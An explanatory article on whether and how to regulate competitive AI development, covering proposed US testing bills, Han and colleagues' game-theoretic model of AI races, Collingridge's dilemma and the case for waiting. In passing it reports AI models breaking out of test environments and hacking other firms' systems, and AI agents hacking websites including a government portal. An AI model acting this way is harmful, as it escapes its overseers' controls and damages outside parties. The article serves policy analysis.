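# Regulating AI when it is unclear whether racing is dangerous

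## The question and its two possible mistakes

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and lawmakers must decide whether to regulate that competition. Competition can push every developer into taking risks that none of them wanted. It can also be harmless, or bring benefits that a rule would delay or prevent. A rule that suits one of these situations does harm in another, and lawmakers often cannot tell which one they face.

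One choice before the United States Congress in December 2026 is whether outsiders should test a frontier model before its developer may release it. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones of the day.) *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on the subject. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release but leave the checking to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and would set no binding federal safety standards.

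The general idea has a good deal of support. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate in September to require independent audits. That month OpenAI, whose models would face the tests, asked Congress for binding rules that include evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026).

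Whether such a rule would do any good depends on what the competition is like. Suppose that testing takes three months and that two companies are about to release rival models. If an untested model is very likely to fail badly, any sensible company would test anyway, so the law adds little except paperwork. If the danger is somewhat smaller, each company would still prefer that both test, but neither waits, because a company that waits alone loses its customers to the other. The law then achieves what neither company can alone, because it makes the rival wait too. If the danger is so small that the likely damage is slight compared with what people gain from having the model three months sooner, the same law delays that gain for everyone and prevents very little harm.

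These cases follow the mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which studies when competition in AI needs regulating. In the safe-by-default zone, developers choose safe development without a law, and society prefers that they do. In the harmful-race zone, competition leads developers to develop unsafely, although everyone would do better developing safely. In the innovation zone, competition leads to fast and risky development, which also serves society best. Rules against unsafe development have no effect in the safe-by-default zone, raise welfare in the harmful-race zone and may lower it in the innovation zone. In a short race, the borders between the zones depend on how dangerous it is to skip safety work and how much speed a developer gains by skipping it.

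Requests from AI companies and their employees are some evidence about which zone we are in, but not enough to settle the matter. OpenAI's request is what one would expect from a developer caught in a harmful race. So is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But a market leader might also welcome tests that its smaller rivals can hardly afford.

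### Many races

An AI race is competition in which developers gain from reaching an AI capability before their rivals. Firms that compete on price or service are not necessarily in a race, because they may not care much who started first.

Members of Han's team wrote in The Conversation that there are hundreds of such races, with some research centres competing to produce marketing software and others to pair AI with military hardware. The competitors may be companies or countries. These races may not all fall in the same zone. In the team's simulations, developers who always skipped safety precautions won the short races but did not always win the long ones, and regulating long races could hold back useful work. A single rule for every race would therefore be wrong for some of them. To avoid that, a regulator would need to know roughly how long each race will last, which is hard to predict.

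Talk of a race can also help to create one. The journal version of the model, *To Regulate or Not*, cites the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences. If a company's managers think a rival is about to overtake them, they may cut their testing short even if they are wrong, and the rival then has a real reason to hurry.

### What each mistake looks like from outside

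Over-regulation restricts development whose benefits exceed its harms, while under-regulation fails to restrict development whose harms exceed its benefits. Both mistakes depend on what is restricted rather than on the number of rules, so a country can make both at once, for example by holding up software that reads X-rays while leaving a dangerous frontier model alone. Choosing the right target does not guarantee a good rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, treats regulation as a kind of technology that reduces some risks and brings harms of its own.

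Failing to regulate a dangerous technology is a more visible mistake than delaying a useful one. If disaster follows, there are victims and usually an inquiry. The people harmed by a delay never learn what they lost. For example, if a rule prevents a drug from being developed, neither the patients who die without it nor the official who wrote the rule will know that the drug was possible.

Governments may not always err towards caution, even though only one of their two possible mistakes makes the news, because a rule's success is as hard to see as the other mistake. If compulsory testing prevents a disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. After ten years without a disaster, the rule's supporters will credit the rule and its opponents will call it a waste, and the evidence will be consistent with both views.

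Before any accident, the benefits of a technology tend to be more visible than its harms, which works against caution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that deals mainly with environmental, health and safety risks, describes a typical pattern in which the benefits of an innovation are concrete and immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are diffuse, delayed and collective. Opponents of an early rule can point to a product and its customers, while its supporters have only a forecast. An accident reverses this advantage, so which mistake a legislature is more likely to make may depend a good deal on whether it votes before or after one.

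Comparing places sometimes reveals the hidden harms. If one country approves a drug years before another, researchers can estimate how much harm the delay did. This is harder with AI models, because the same models are used in many places. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that one state's transparency law can have effects across the country, since anyone can read the disclosures. A state without such a law is therefore a poor control for a state with one.

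### Risk and deep uncertainty

This would matter less if lawmakers knew the odds. A motor insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but it can estimate from long records how many will, and it sets its prices accordingly. This is risk in the narrow sense, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are reliable. If Congress had reliable odds that an untested frontier model would cause harm, and a figure for the damage, it could compare the expected damage with the losses from a three-month delay. People would still disagree about the figures, but they would know which figures were in dispute.

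Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel regard uncertainties that cannot readily be given probabilities as more important and harder to deal with than statistical ones. They quote the analyst Quade, who remarked in 1989 that statistical uncertainties are "among the least of our worries".

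The distinction has practical consequences for AI. In a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs complains that the companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other firms' systems. Two experts could accept every detail of such an incident, yet one might take it as a warning of worse to come and the other as a sign that testing catches problems while they are small. Because they disagree about how small failures relate to large ones, ten more such incidents might bring them no closer to agreement. Han and colleagues turned to a theoretical model because data on the race were hard to get. A regulator can use their model to work out what follows from being in a given zone, but needs data from elsewhere to determine which zone applies.

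### Collingridge's dilemma

If lawmakers wait for better information about a technology, it may be harder to control by the time they have it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects are coming and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that one or both conditions were often missing. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his central passage: in the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time those consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

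*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today these effects are obvious, but change is hard. Technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Companies, workers and customers also come to rely on a product, which gives them reasons to resist a rule against it.

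Experience shows that technologies can be controlled, even though the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they can't. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts. The article finds that control has worked best where the mechanism of harm was familiar even though the technology was new, or where, as in aviation and nuclear power, a technically competent industry built layers of safeguards into its equipment and routines. Control has gone worse where the mechanism was new or the technology's capabilities were broad and hard to define. General-purpose AI looks more like these hard cases, though it resembles nuclear power in having few leading developers. Acting later, as countries did with cars, is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible, and much of the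 disagreement about advanced AI is over whether it meets that condition.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that their mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that in a technology's early days nobody can say how much is worth spending on it. For example, someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have set a budget for monitoring it. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but Croy's conclusion is moderate. He holds that people can usually predict to some degree, and that while they know little they should include some correctable options among those they pursue.

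*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviewed the science for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This is close to Collingridge's problem, except that the rule, as well as the technology, may become hard to change.

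### The law in December 2026

In the United States, most of the legislation on frontier models comes from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when a technology develops faster than detailed rules can be written. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is a weaker test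 than checking whether the framework is good. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute, but the executive branch has acted without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this and later steps amount to licensing without a law. The European Union has a general AI Act, but has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

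People disagree about whether and how to change these arrangements. Some would wait for evidence of harm, while others would act sooner because the evidence may come too late to be useful. A middle position favours provisional rules that expire or tighten on terms the law sets in advance. Other proposals include regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, and penalties for companies that break voluntary safety promises. The disagreement is partly about facts: what makes a race harmful, whether the present one is, and how much harm past regulatory mistakes have done. But people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to choose a rule when nobody can give reliable odds.

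## A model with three kinds of AI race

Han and colleagues derive their three zones from a game in which two developers race for a large prize. Each developer can take safety precautions or skip them to save time and money. The borders between the zones follow from a few lines of algebra, so it is fairly easy to see which assumptions they depend on.

### The rules of the game

The race is W steps long, and in each round every developer chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs c and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves the developer forward s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a developer that always chooses it finishes in W/s rounds. For example, if a project takes nine months with testing and six months without it, s is 1.5.

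In each round, developers earn a total of b from the market for the products they have so far, split in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize B, which is much larger than b. Developers who finish together share the prize.

A developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability is p if it skips precautions in every round, p/2 if it skips them in half the rounds, and zero if it never skips them. A regulator or the public may also find out that a developer is unsafe. That developer then earns nothing from the market in that round, and a safe rival takes all of b.

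Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, as does *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which language models play the game. With these values and no detection, two safe developers each receive 2 from the market, pay 1 for safety and keep 1. Two unsafe developers each keep 2. If only one is unsafe, it takes 60% of the market and earns 2.4, while its safe rival keeps 0.6 after paying for safety. In any single round, a developer therefore earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Only the risk of a setback or of detection can make safety worthwhile.

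Nobody in the model works out the best strategy. Instead, successful strategies spread by imitation, as in evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how behaviour spreads in animal populations. A typical simulation has 100 developers, who race in pairs. Each is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the round before. From time to time a developer compares its payoff with another's, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

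1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β measures how strongly developers respond to success. If β is 0.1, a developer copies someone who earns 20 more per round with probability 0.88, and someone who earns the same with probability 0.5. Very occasionally, a developer tries a different strategy at random.

Competition "selects" safe development if a lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In a large population, this happens if a safe developer earns more on average than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

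### The two borders in a short race

A race is short, in the model's sense, if the prize divided by the number of rounds (B/W) is far larger than b. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so we can ignore the market and the cost of safety. Taking half the prize spread over W rounds as the unit, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
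|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize equally. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize and the safe one gets nothing. The unsafe developer also finishes in fewer rounds, which multiplies its payoff per round by s, but it loses the prize if it has a setback, which happens with probability 1 − p. If both are unsafe, each has half the expected payoff of an unsafe developer with a safe rival.

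By society's interest, Han and colleagues mean the average payoff of the developers. If everyone is safe, the average is 1, and if everyone is unsafe, it is s(1 − p). Society therefore prefers safety when

1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out what competition selects, we add up each row of the table. Safety wins when

1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(3s).

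The borders differ because competition rewards developers for taking the prize from a safe rival, which is of no use to society. It only moves money from one developer to another, whereas finishing sooner benefits everyone in the model.

With s = 1.5, society's border is at 0.33 and the border for competition is at 0.78. Three values of p show what a ban on unsafe development would do, supposing that everyone obeys it and it costs nothing to enforce:

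| Setback probability | Payoff if all are unsafe | Payoff if all are safe | Competition selects | Zone | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | Unsafe | Innovation | Payoffs fall by a sixth |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Unsafe | Harmful race | Payoffs rise by two thirds |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | Safe | Safe by default | None |

At p = 0.6 the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with a safe rival can raise its payoff from 1 to 1.2 by skipping precautions, and one with an unsafe rival can raise it from 0 to 0.6. Each therefore does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.6 instead of the 1 they would each get if both were safe.

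Conditional safety does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer starts to skip safety precautions once it sees its rival do so, but by then it has fallen behind in the first round, and it never catches up. The threat to retaliate therefore has very little effect, and the border does not move.

Detection hardly matters either, because a developer that is caught loses some market revenue but keeps its place in the race. Han and colleagues found the same result in short races even when the developer lost its market revenue for many rounds afterwards. A fine that is small relative to the prize would therefore do little to change behaviour in such a race. A regulator has to affect who wins the prize, for example by refusing to let an untested model be released.

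### Some consequences of the formulas

The innovation zone allows for a lot of risk. With s = 1.5, society in the model prefers unsafe development even if it gives every developer a 30% chance of losing everything. Payoffs are averaged per round, so a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time counts for one and a half times as much. That is reasonable if the developers can go straight on to an equally valuable race. If there is only one prize, and waiting a few months for it does little harm, the formula overstates the value of speed. If we counted total payoffs and ignored time, society would prefer safety at any p above zero, and a short race would have no innovation zone.

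The harmful-race zone remains wide even when skipping safety saves hardly any time. With s = 1.1, society's border falls to 0.09, but competition still selects unsafe development up to 0.70. This second border never falls below two thirds, however small the speed advantage, because the winner takes the whole prize and the smallest lead is enough to win. If safety work turned out to cause only slight delays, companies might still skip it without a rule. The case for a rule would then be stronger, because the rule would cause less delay for society.

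Even in the safe-by-default zone, whether a developer chooses to be safe can depend on its rival. At p = 0.9, if both developers are safe, one that starts cutting corners sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0.3. But if its rival is unsafe, a developer earns 0.15 by being unsafe too and almost nothing by being safe. In a large population where developers copy successful ones, safe behavior tends to become dominant eventually, because pairs of safe developers do much better than anyone else. Two companies that face only each other could remain stuck in an unsafe race that neither wants, and a law would then help. Han and colleagues similarly say that encouragement can be useful outside the harmful-race zone while developers are still finding out what works.

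### Long races

In a long race, the prize is so far off that developers depend on what they earn along the way. A prize of 10,000 that takes a million rounds to reach is worth only 0.01 per round, so we can ignore it. Speed then makes no difference to society, because the market pays b in every round however fast the developers work. With no detection, two safe developers each earn b/2 − c and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p)b/2. Safety is therefore better for society when p, the probability of a setback, is greater than 2c/b, the share of revenue that precautions use up. With b = 4 and c = 1, that share is a half.

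The intermediate zone is now reversed. Developers in it are too cautious, and Han and colleagues conclude that society would gain if they took more risks. Monitoring is one reason. Suppose that p is 0.1 and that unsafe developers have a 50% chance of detection in each round. The model's formulas then give these payoffs:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 1.8 |
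| Developer is unsafe | 1.08 | 1.35 |

Developers would each earn more if all were unsafe (1.35) than if all were safe (1). But competition selects safety, because a safe developer's payoffs against a safe and an unsafe rival add up to more (1 + 1.8) than an unsafe developer's (1.08 + 1.35). A safe developer does well against an unsafe one because it gets the whole market whenever its rival is found out, but society gains nothing from this transfer. If the regulator stopped monitoring, all the developers would become unsafe and their payoffs would rise to 1.8. Monitoring can be worthwhile in a long race, though, as Han and colleagues find that an intermediate amount gives the highest welfare when p is high.

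This reversal depends on safety being expensive. With c = 1, precautions take half of a safe developer's revenue. If they took a tenth, two safe developers would earn 1.8 each, while two unsafe ones would earn at most 1.5 each under the same monitoring. Society would then prefer safety at every value of p.

Conditional safety produces a second version of the reversal that needs no monitoring, but it seems to rest on a mistake, or at least an odd choice. With no detection, conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones whenever p is above 0.25, although society prefers safety only above 0.5. But a conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round onwards. By the model's own rule, it should face nearly the full probability of a setback, yet the payoff formula gives it none. Including the setback moves the border for conditional safety from 0.25 to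 0.5, the same as society's, which removes this version of the reversal. The version with monitoring is unaffected because it involves developers who are always safe. Still, it would be a mistake to loosen the rules for a real industry because of this result without first checking what its precautions cost.

### More competitors and unequal ones

More competitors make short races more dangerous. In a race among N developers, society's border stays at 1 − 1/s, but competition selects safety only when

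p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

For two developers, N × H is 3, which gives the formula above. For five it is about 11.4, and with s = 1.5 the border moves from 0.78 to 0.94. At p = 0.9 a ban would have no effect on a race between two developers, but among five it would prevent a disaster for nearly all of them. The reason is that one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. (When Pham and colleagues had three to five language models play the game, adding players had no consistent effect.)

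In long races, extra competitors also raise society's border. Without detection, the border is Nc/b, so with b = 6 and c = 1 it rises from 0.33 for two developers to 0.83 for five. It rises because each developer pays for its own precautions while the market stays the same size. If developers could share some of the work, such as designing tests, the border would rise less.

The model so far assumes that each developer is equally likely to compete with any other. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) instead placed developers on a network, where each races against its neighbours and copies them. The results barely changed when every developer had the same number of neighbours, but they changed considerably when most had a few and a small number of "hubs" had very many. With hubs, unsafe development was less common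 in short races, and regulation was needed for a smaller range of risks.

Hubs are influential because they take part in many races at once and add up the winnings, so they earn more than their neighbours, who then copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links in the 2020 preprint of the paper, the benefit of inequality almost disappeared. Inequality therefore helps only if large developers profit from competing in many races and smaller ones copy them.

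If they do, a regulator may be able to concentrate on a few companies. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of the hubs permanently safe, regardless of the effect on those hubs' payoffs. In short races, this moved much of the network towards safety when p was in the harmful-race zone. When p was in the innovation zone, the other developers mostly carried on as before, so regulating there by mistake did fairly little harm. This makes the approach attractive when nobody knows which zone applies. In long races, however, making only the largest hub in a network of a thousand developers permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when society would have been better off with more risk. It is also unclear how well results from a network of that size apply to frontier AI, where only a handful of companies lead.

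### Who bears the setback

The assumption that matters most for regulation is that a setback hurts only the developer who caused it. Many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on others. If an AI model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and the developer may lose very little.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which the damage spreads. When an unsafe developer has a setback, its safe rival also loses a fraction of its payoff, up to the whole of it. In short races neither border moves, but that is because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the race and has almost no payoff left to lose. In long races, where it does have a payoff to lose, spreading the damage makes unsafe development more common, because developing safely no longer protects a developer from the damage. In both cases the model counts only harm to the developers,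 not harm to the public.

Some of the same researchers have since defended the focus on developers. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons and argue that many of the worst risks of advanced AI "may fall first and most directly" on its developers and immediate users. That may be true of some risks, such as a system that damages its own company's computers. But users, like bystanders, are not players in the game, so the calculation also leaves out harm to them. Even if a developer suffers first, it can lose only what it has, and a disaster can do other people far more damage than any company is worth.

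It is easy to add this external harm to the short race. The following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from Han and colleagues. Suppose that each setback costs outsiders x times as much as the developer loses. If everyone is unsafe, each developer still earns s(1 − p) on average, but outsiders now lose s × p × x for each developer. Society prefers safety when

1 > s(1 − p) − spx, which is the same as p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + x).

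The developers' own payoffs are the same as before, so competition still selects unsafe development up to 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the zones become:

| Harm to outsiders, relative to the developer's loss | Innovation zone | Harmful-race zone | Safe-by-default zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (x = 0) | p below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
| Equal (x = 1) | p below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |
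| Nine times as large (x = 9) | p below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |

The innovation zone shrinks as the harmful-race zone expands into it. At p = 0.2, a ban lowered welfare by a sixth in the original model. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does, unsafe development is worth 0.9 and the same ban raises welfare to 1. If they lose nine times as much, unsafe development is worth −1.5, which is worse than no race at all, yet competition still leads developers to choose it.

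The model also leaves out the benefits of AI to outsiders. If successful development, safe or not, is worth g times as much to outsiders as to the developer, x in the formula becomes x/(1 + g). With x = 9 and g = 2, society's border is at 0.08 instead of 0.03. Benefits to the public therefore restore part of the innovation zone, but when x is large they would have to be very large to restore most of it. Someone who thinks the present race is in the innovation zone needs a view on how likely a setback is and how the possible damage to the public compares with the benefits.

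A law that made developers pay for the harm they cause would move the other border by making it more expensive to be unsafe, but only up to the point where they ran out of money.

### What else the model leaves out

In the model, safety always slows a developer down. In practice, testing sometimes finds a fault early that would have taken months to repair later, so the careful developer may be faster. Development in each round of the model is also either safe or unsafe, whereas a real company decides how many tests to run and which results to act on.

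The model gives the entire prize to the winner. Han, Leibo and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of existing race models, since several AI systems can coexist at different prices and for different uses, as open and proprietary models do now. If the gap between first and second place were smaller, developers would be less tempted to cut corners. They also criticise these models for leaving out users, who might abandon an unsafe product after a scandal and so punish its developer without any law. Later economic models of AI races relax some of these assumptions, and other versions of this model add punishment for unsafe developers or let rivals make commitments to each other.

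Imitation is another weak point when the model is applied to frontier AI. In the model, strategies spread because developers see how others have done in many races, including those that ended badly. If there are only a few companies and the race that matters happens once, they will have no such record to learn from. They would have to act on what they expect, and they may underestimate p. This is a reason to be especially wary of the safe-by-default zone, because developers there act safely only if they know how dangerous the alternative is.

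Han and colleagues themselves mention further gaps in their model. If unsafe behaviour is discovered, the race might take longer, perhaps because people lose trust in AI. A goal such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks) may also depend on the results of several races of different lengths.

The main limitation is that nobody has measured the parameters. The values b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 are illustrative. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a version of the game, but they also chose the speeds and risks. A regulator could perhaps estimate s by asking how long safety work takes. It is much harder to estimate p, the probability of a setback for a developer that ignores every precaution for the whole race. The leading AI companies all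 do some safety work, so even a complete record of their accidents would not reveal p directly. Small differences in p can also change which policy is better. With s = 1.5 and no harm to outsiders, a regulator should oppose a ban on unsafe development if it estimates p at 0.3, but support one if it estimates p at 0.4.

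## The case for waiting until harm is shown

If a small error in estimating the danger can turn a good rule into a bad one, lawmakers may do better to wait. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article from about 2023, quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asking why the United States shouldn't "wait until something bad happens" and regulate AI then. Most people who favour waiting are less blunt, and their priorities differ. Free-market groups would leave most problems to companies and the courts, some computer scientists want public spending on defences, and the Trump administration worries mainly about China.

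### Early rules and bad guesses

*Rules for Robots*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, proposes a four-step test for any AI rule. A regulator must show that a problem exists, define the outcome it wants, list the alternatives and rank them. The steps come from a 1993 executive order and 2003 guidance for federal agencies. The institute thinks most AI proposals skip the first step, which it describes as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase borrowed from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

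That first step is demanding. A few striking examples are not enough, because the problem must be substantial and, usually, systemic. A regulator that believes AI misinformation swung an election has to show that this happened. It must also find the cause. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often because its training data is unrepresentative, requiring staff to correct each mistake does not fix the data.

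Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, show that lawmakers who act early can badly misjudge which AI technologies will matter. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Early state laws in America dealt with undisclosed bots and AI in hiring. A rule can also block a solution to the problem it addresses. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align, which means getting them to do what users intend. If so, a cap on model size would make AI less safe.

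Nuclear power is a historical example used to support waiting. Researchers in the 1950s were exploring dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven" ones. The world ended up with light-water reactors, which even then were not considered the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

The EU added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act before passing it in 2024, so the European example is weaker than it looks. It supports flexible rules at least as well as it supports having no rules, and Bryan and Teodoridis themselves ask for rules that are easy to modify.

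### Courts, small companies and lost time

Existing laws still apply to AI while regulators wait. Using a chatbot to commit fraud is illegal, and a medical device needs approval whether or not it contains AI. Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability to advance restrictions because nobody knows a technology's harms and benefits beforehand. They would restrict developers in advance only when the harms are specific, foreseeable and preventable.

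Waiting for evidence of harm doesn't mean leaving developers alone. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that companies will race to market regardless of safety if they face no liability, and will innovate too little if they face too much. They also describe a theoretical result by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that if harms are irreversible and tend to occur in many industries together, it may be best to keep AI out of high-risk sectors until its use in safer ones has shown that it can be controlled. This exception to waiting covers much of what advocates of early rules fear. Liability is also least useful for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay damages.

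Advocates of waiting add that compliance costs favour large companies. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of annual revenue for one that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, and California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, such exemptions also cover small companies with dangerous models.

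Rules may also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Once a rule exists, the auditors who earn fees from it and the companies that have already paid to comply have an interest in keeping it. Still, the EU's decision to postpone the duties it set for high-risk AI systems shows that legislators can back away from a rule, at least before it takes effect.

Regulation can also do harm by delaying useful products. If an AI tool for detecting cancer would save 1,000 lives a year, holding it back three months for testing would mean 250 more deaths, unless the testing found a fault that would have killed more people. Economists have estimated losses of this kind for delayed medicines. Waiting to regulate has value too, because lawmakers may learn something that changes their minds.

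### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach some of the same conclusions for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new tool. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools slowly. They argue that society therefore has time to respond to problems as they appear.

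Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving away passwords. An AI model often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so better email filters may do more good than restrictions on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful models to a few approved developers. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on a handful of systems, any of which might fail. Unlike the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which commends "regulation by markets", they see a large role for government in building defences and collecting information.

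Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on slow adoption, so rapid progress in AI capabilities alone does not refute it. But AI can harm people who have not adopted it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other AI companies then reported similar incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that websites need better security, but the owners of millions of websites may not be able to improve it as fast as a few companies can improve their agents.

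### How much evidence is enough

Those hacks might not pass the Competitive Enterprise Institute's first step. They are more than conjecture, but someone could still call them isolated examples, and the institute doesn't say how many examples make a systemic problem. Without a threshold, people using the test can keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues, a group of about twenty researchers that includes Narayanan, argue that governments should base policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. They say governments should encourage companies to evaluate models before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harm after release, and give legal protection to outside researchers who test models in good faith.

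Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already criticised earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and choose what to publish. A law could make them disclose more, but if it must wait for strong evidence of harm, it may never pass, and the evidence would remain unpublished. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They list 15 goals for rules that would help people find and study risks, including registering models and having outsiders assess them.

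The tobacco comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. The argument about disclosure is much stronger. It also applies to the courts, since people harmed by an AI system will find it hard to prove negligence if they can't learn what tests the developer ran. The two papers hardly disagree on what to do next. Casper and colleagues' real disagreement is with anyone who would apply the institute's four steps as strictly to a reporting rule as to a ban.

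Many supporters of waiting and of early action can agree on transparency. Even the market-minded American Enterprise Institute accepts mandatory transparency, and Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours. If several companies report the same kind of failure, a regulator can warn others before it happens to them, and lawmakers can see whether the problem is growing.

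Incident reports alone will not show how dangerous AI is. A company that looks hard for failures will report more of them than a careless rival, and ten incidents in a thousand uses is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. Regulators therefore also need to know how much companies test and how widely people use each model. Even with reports in hand, the two sides will disagree again unless they have agreed beforehand what number or severity of incidents would justify a stricter rule.

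### The Trump administration's position

President Trump has opposed strict regulation but accepted some safeguards. Newsday (2026) reported that in June 2026 he signed an order letting the government, with the developer's consent, examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. He had pulled an earlier version because he feared it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026).

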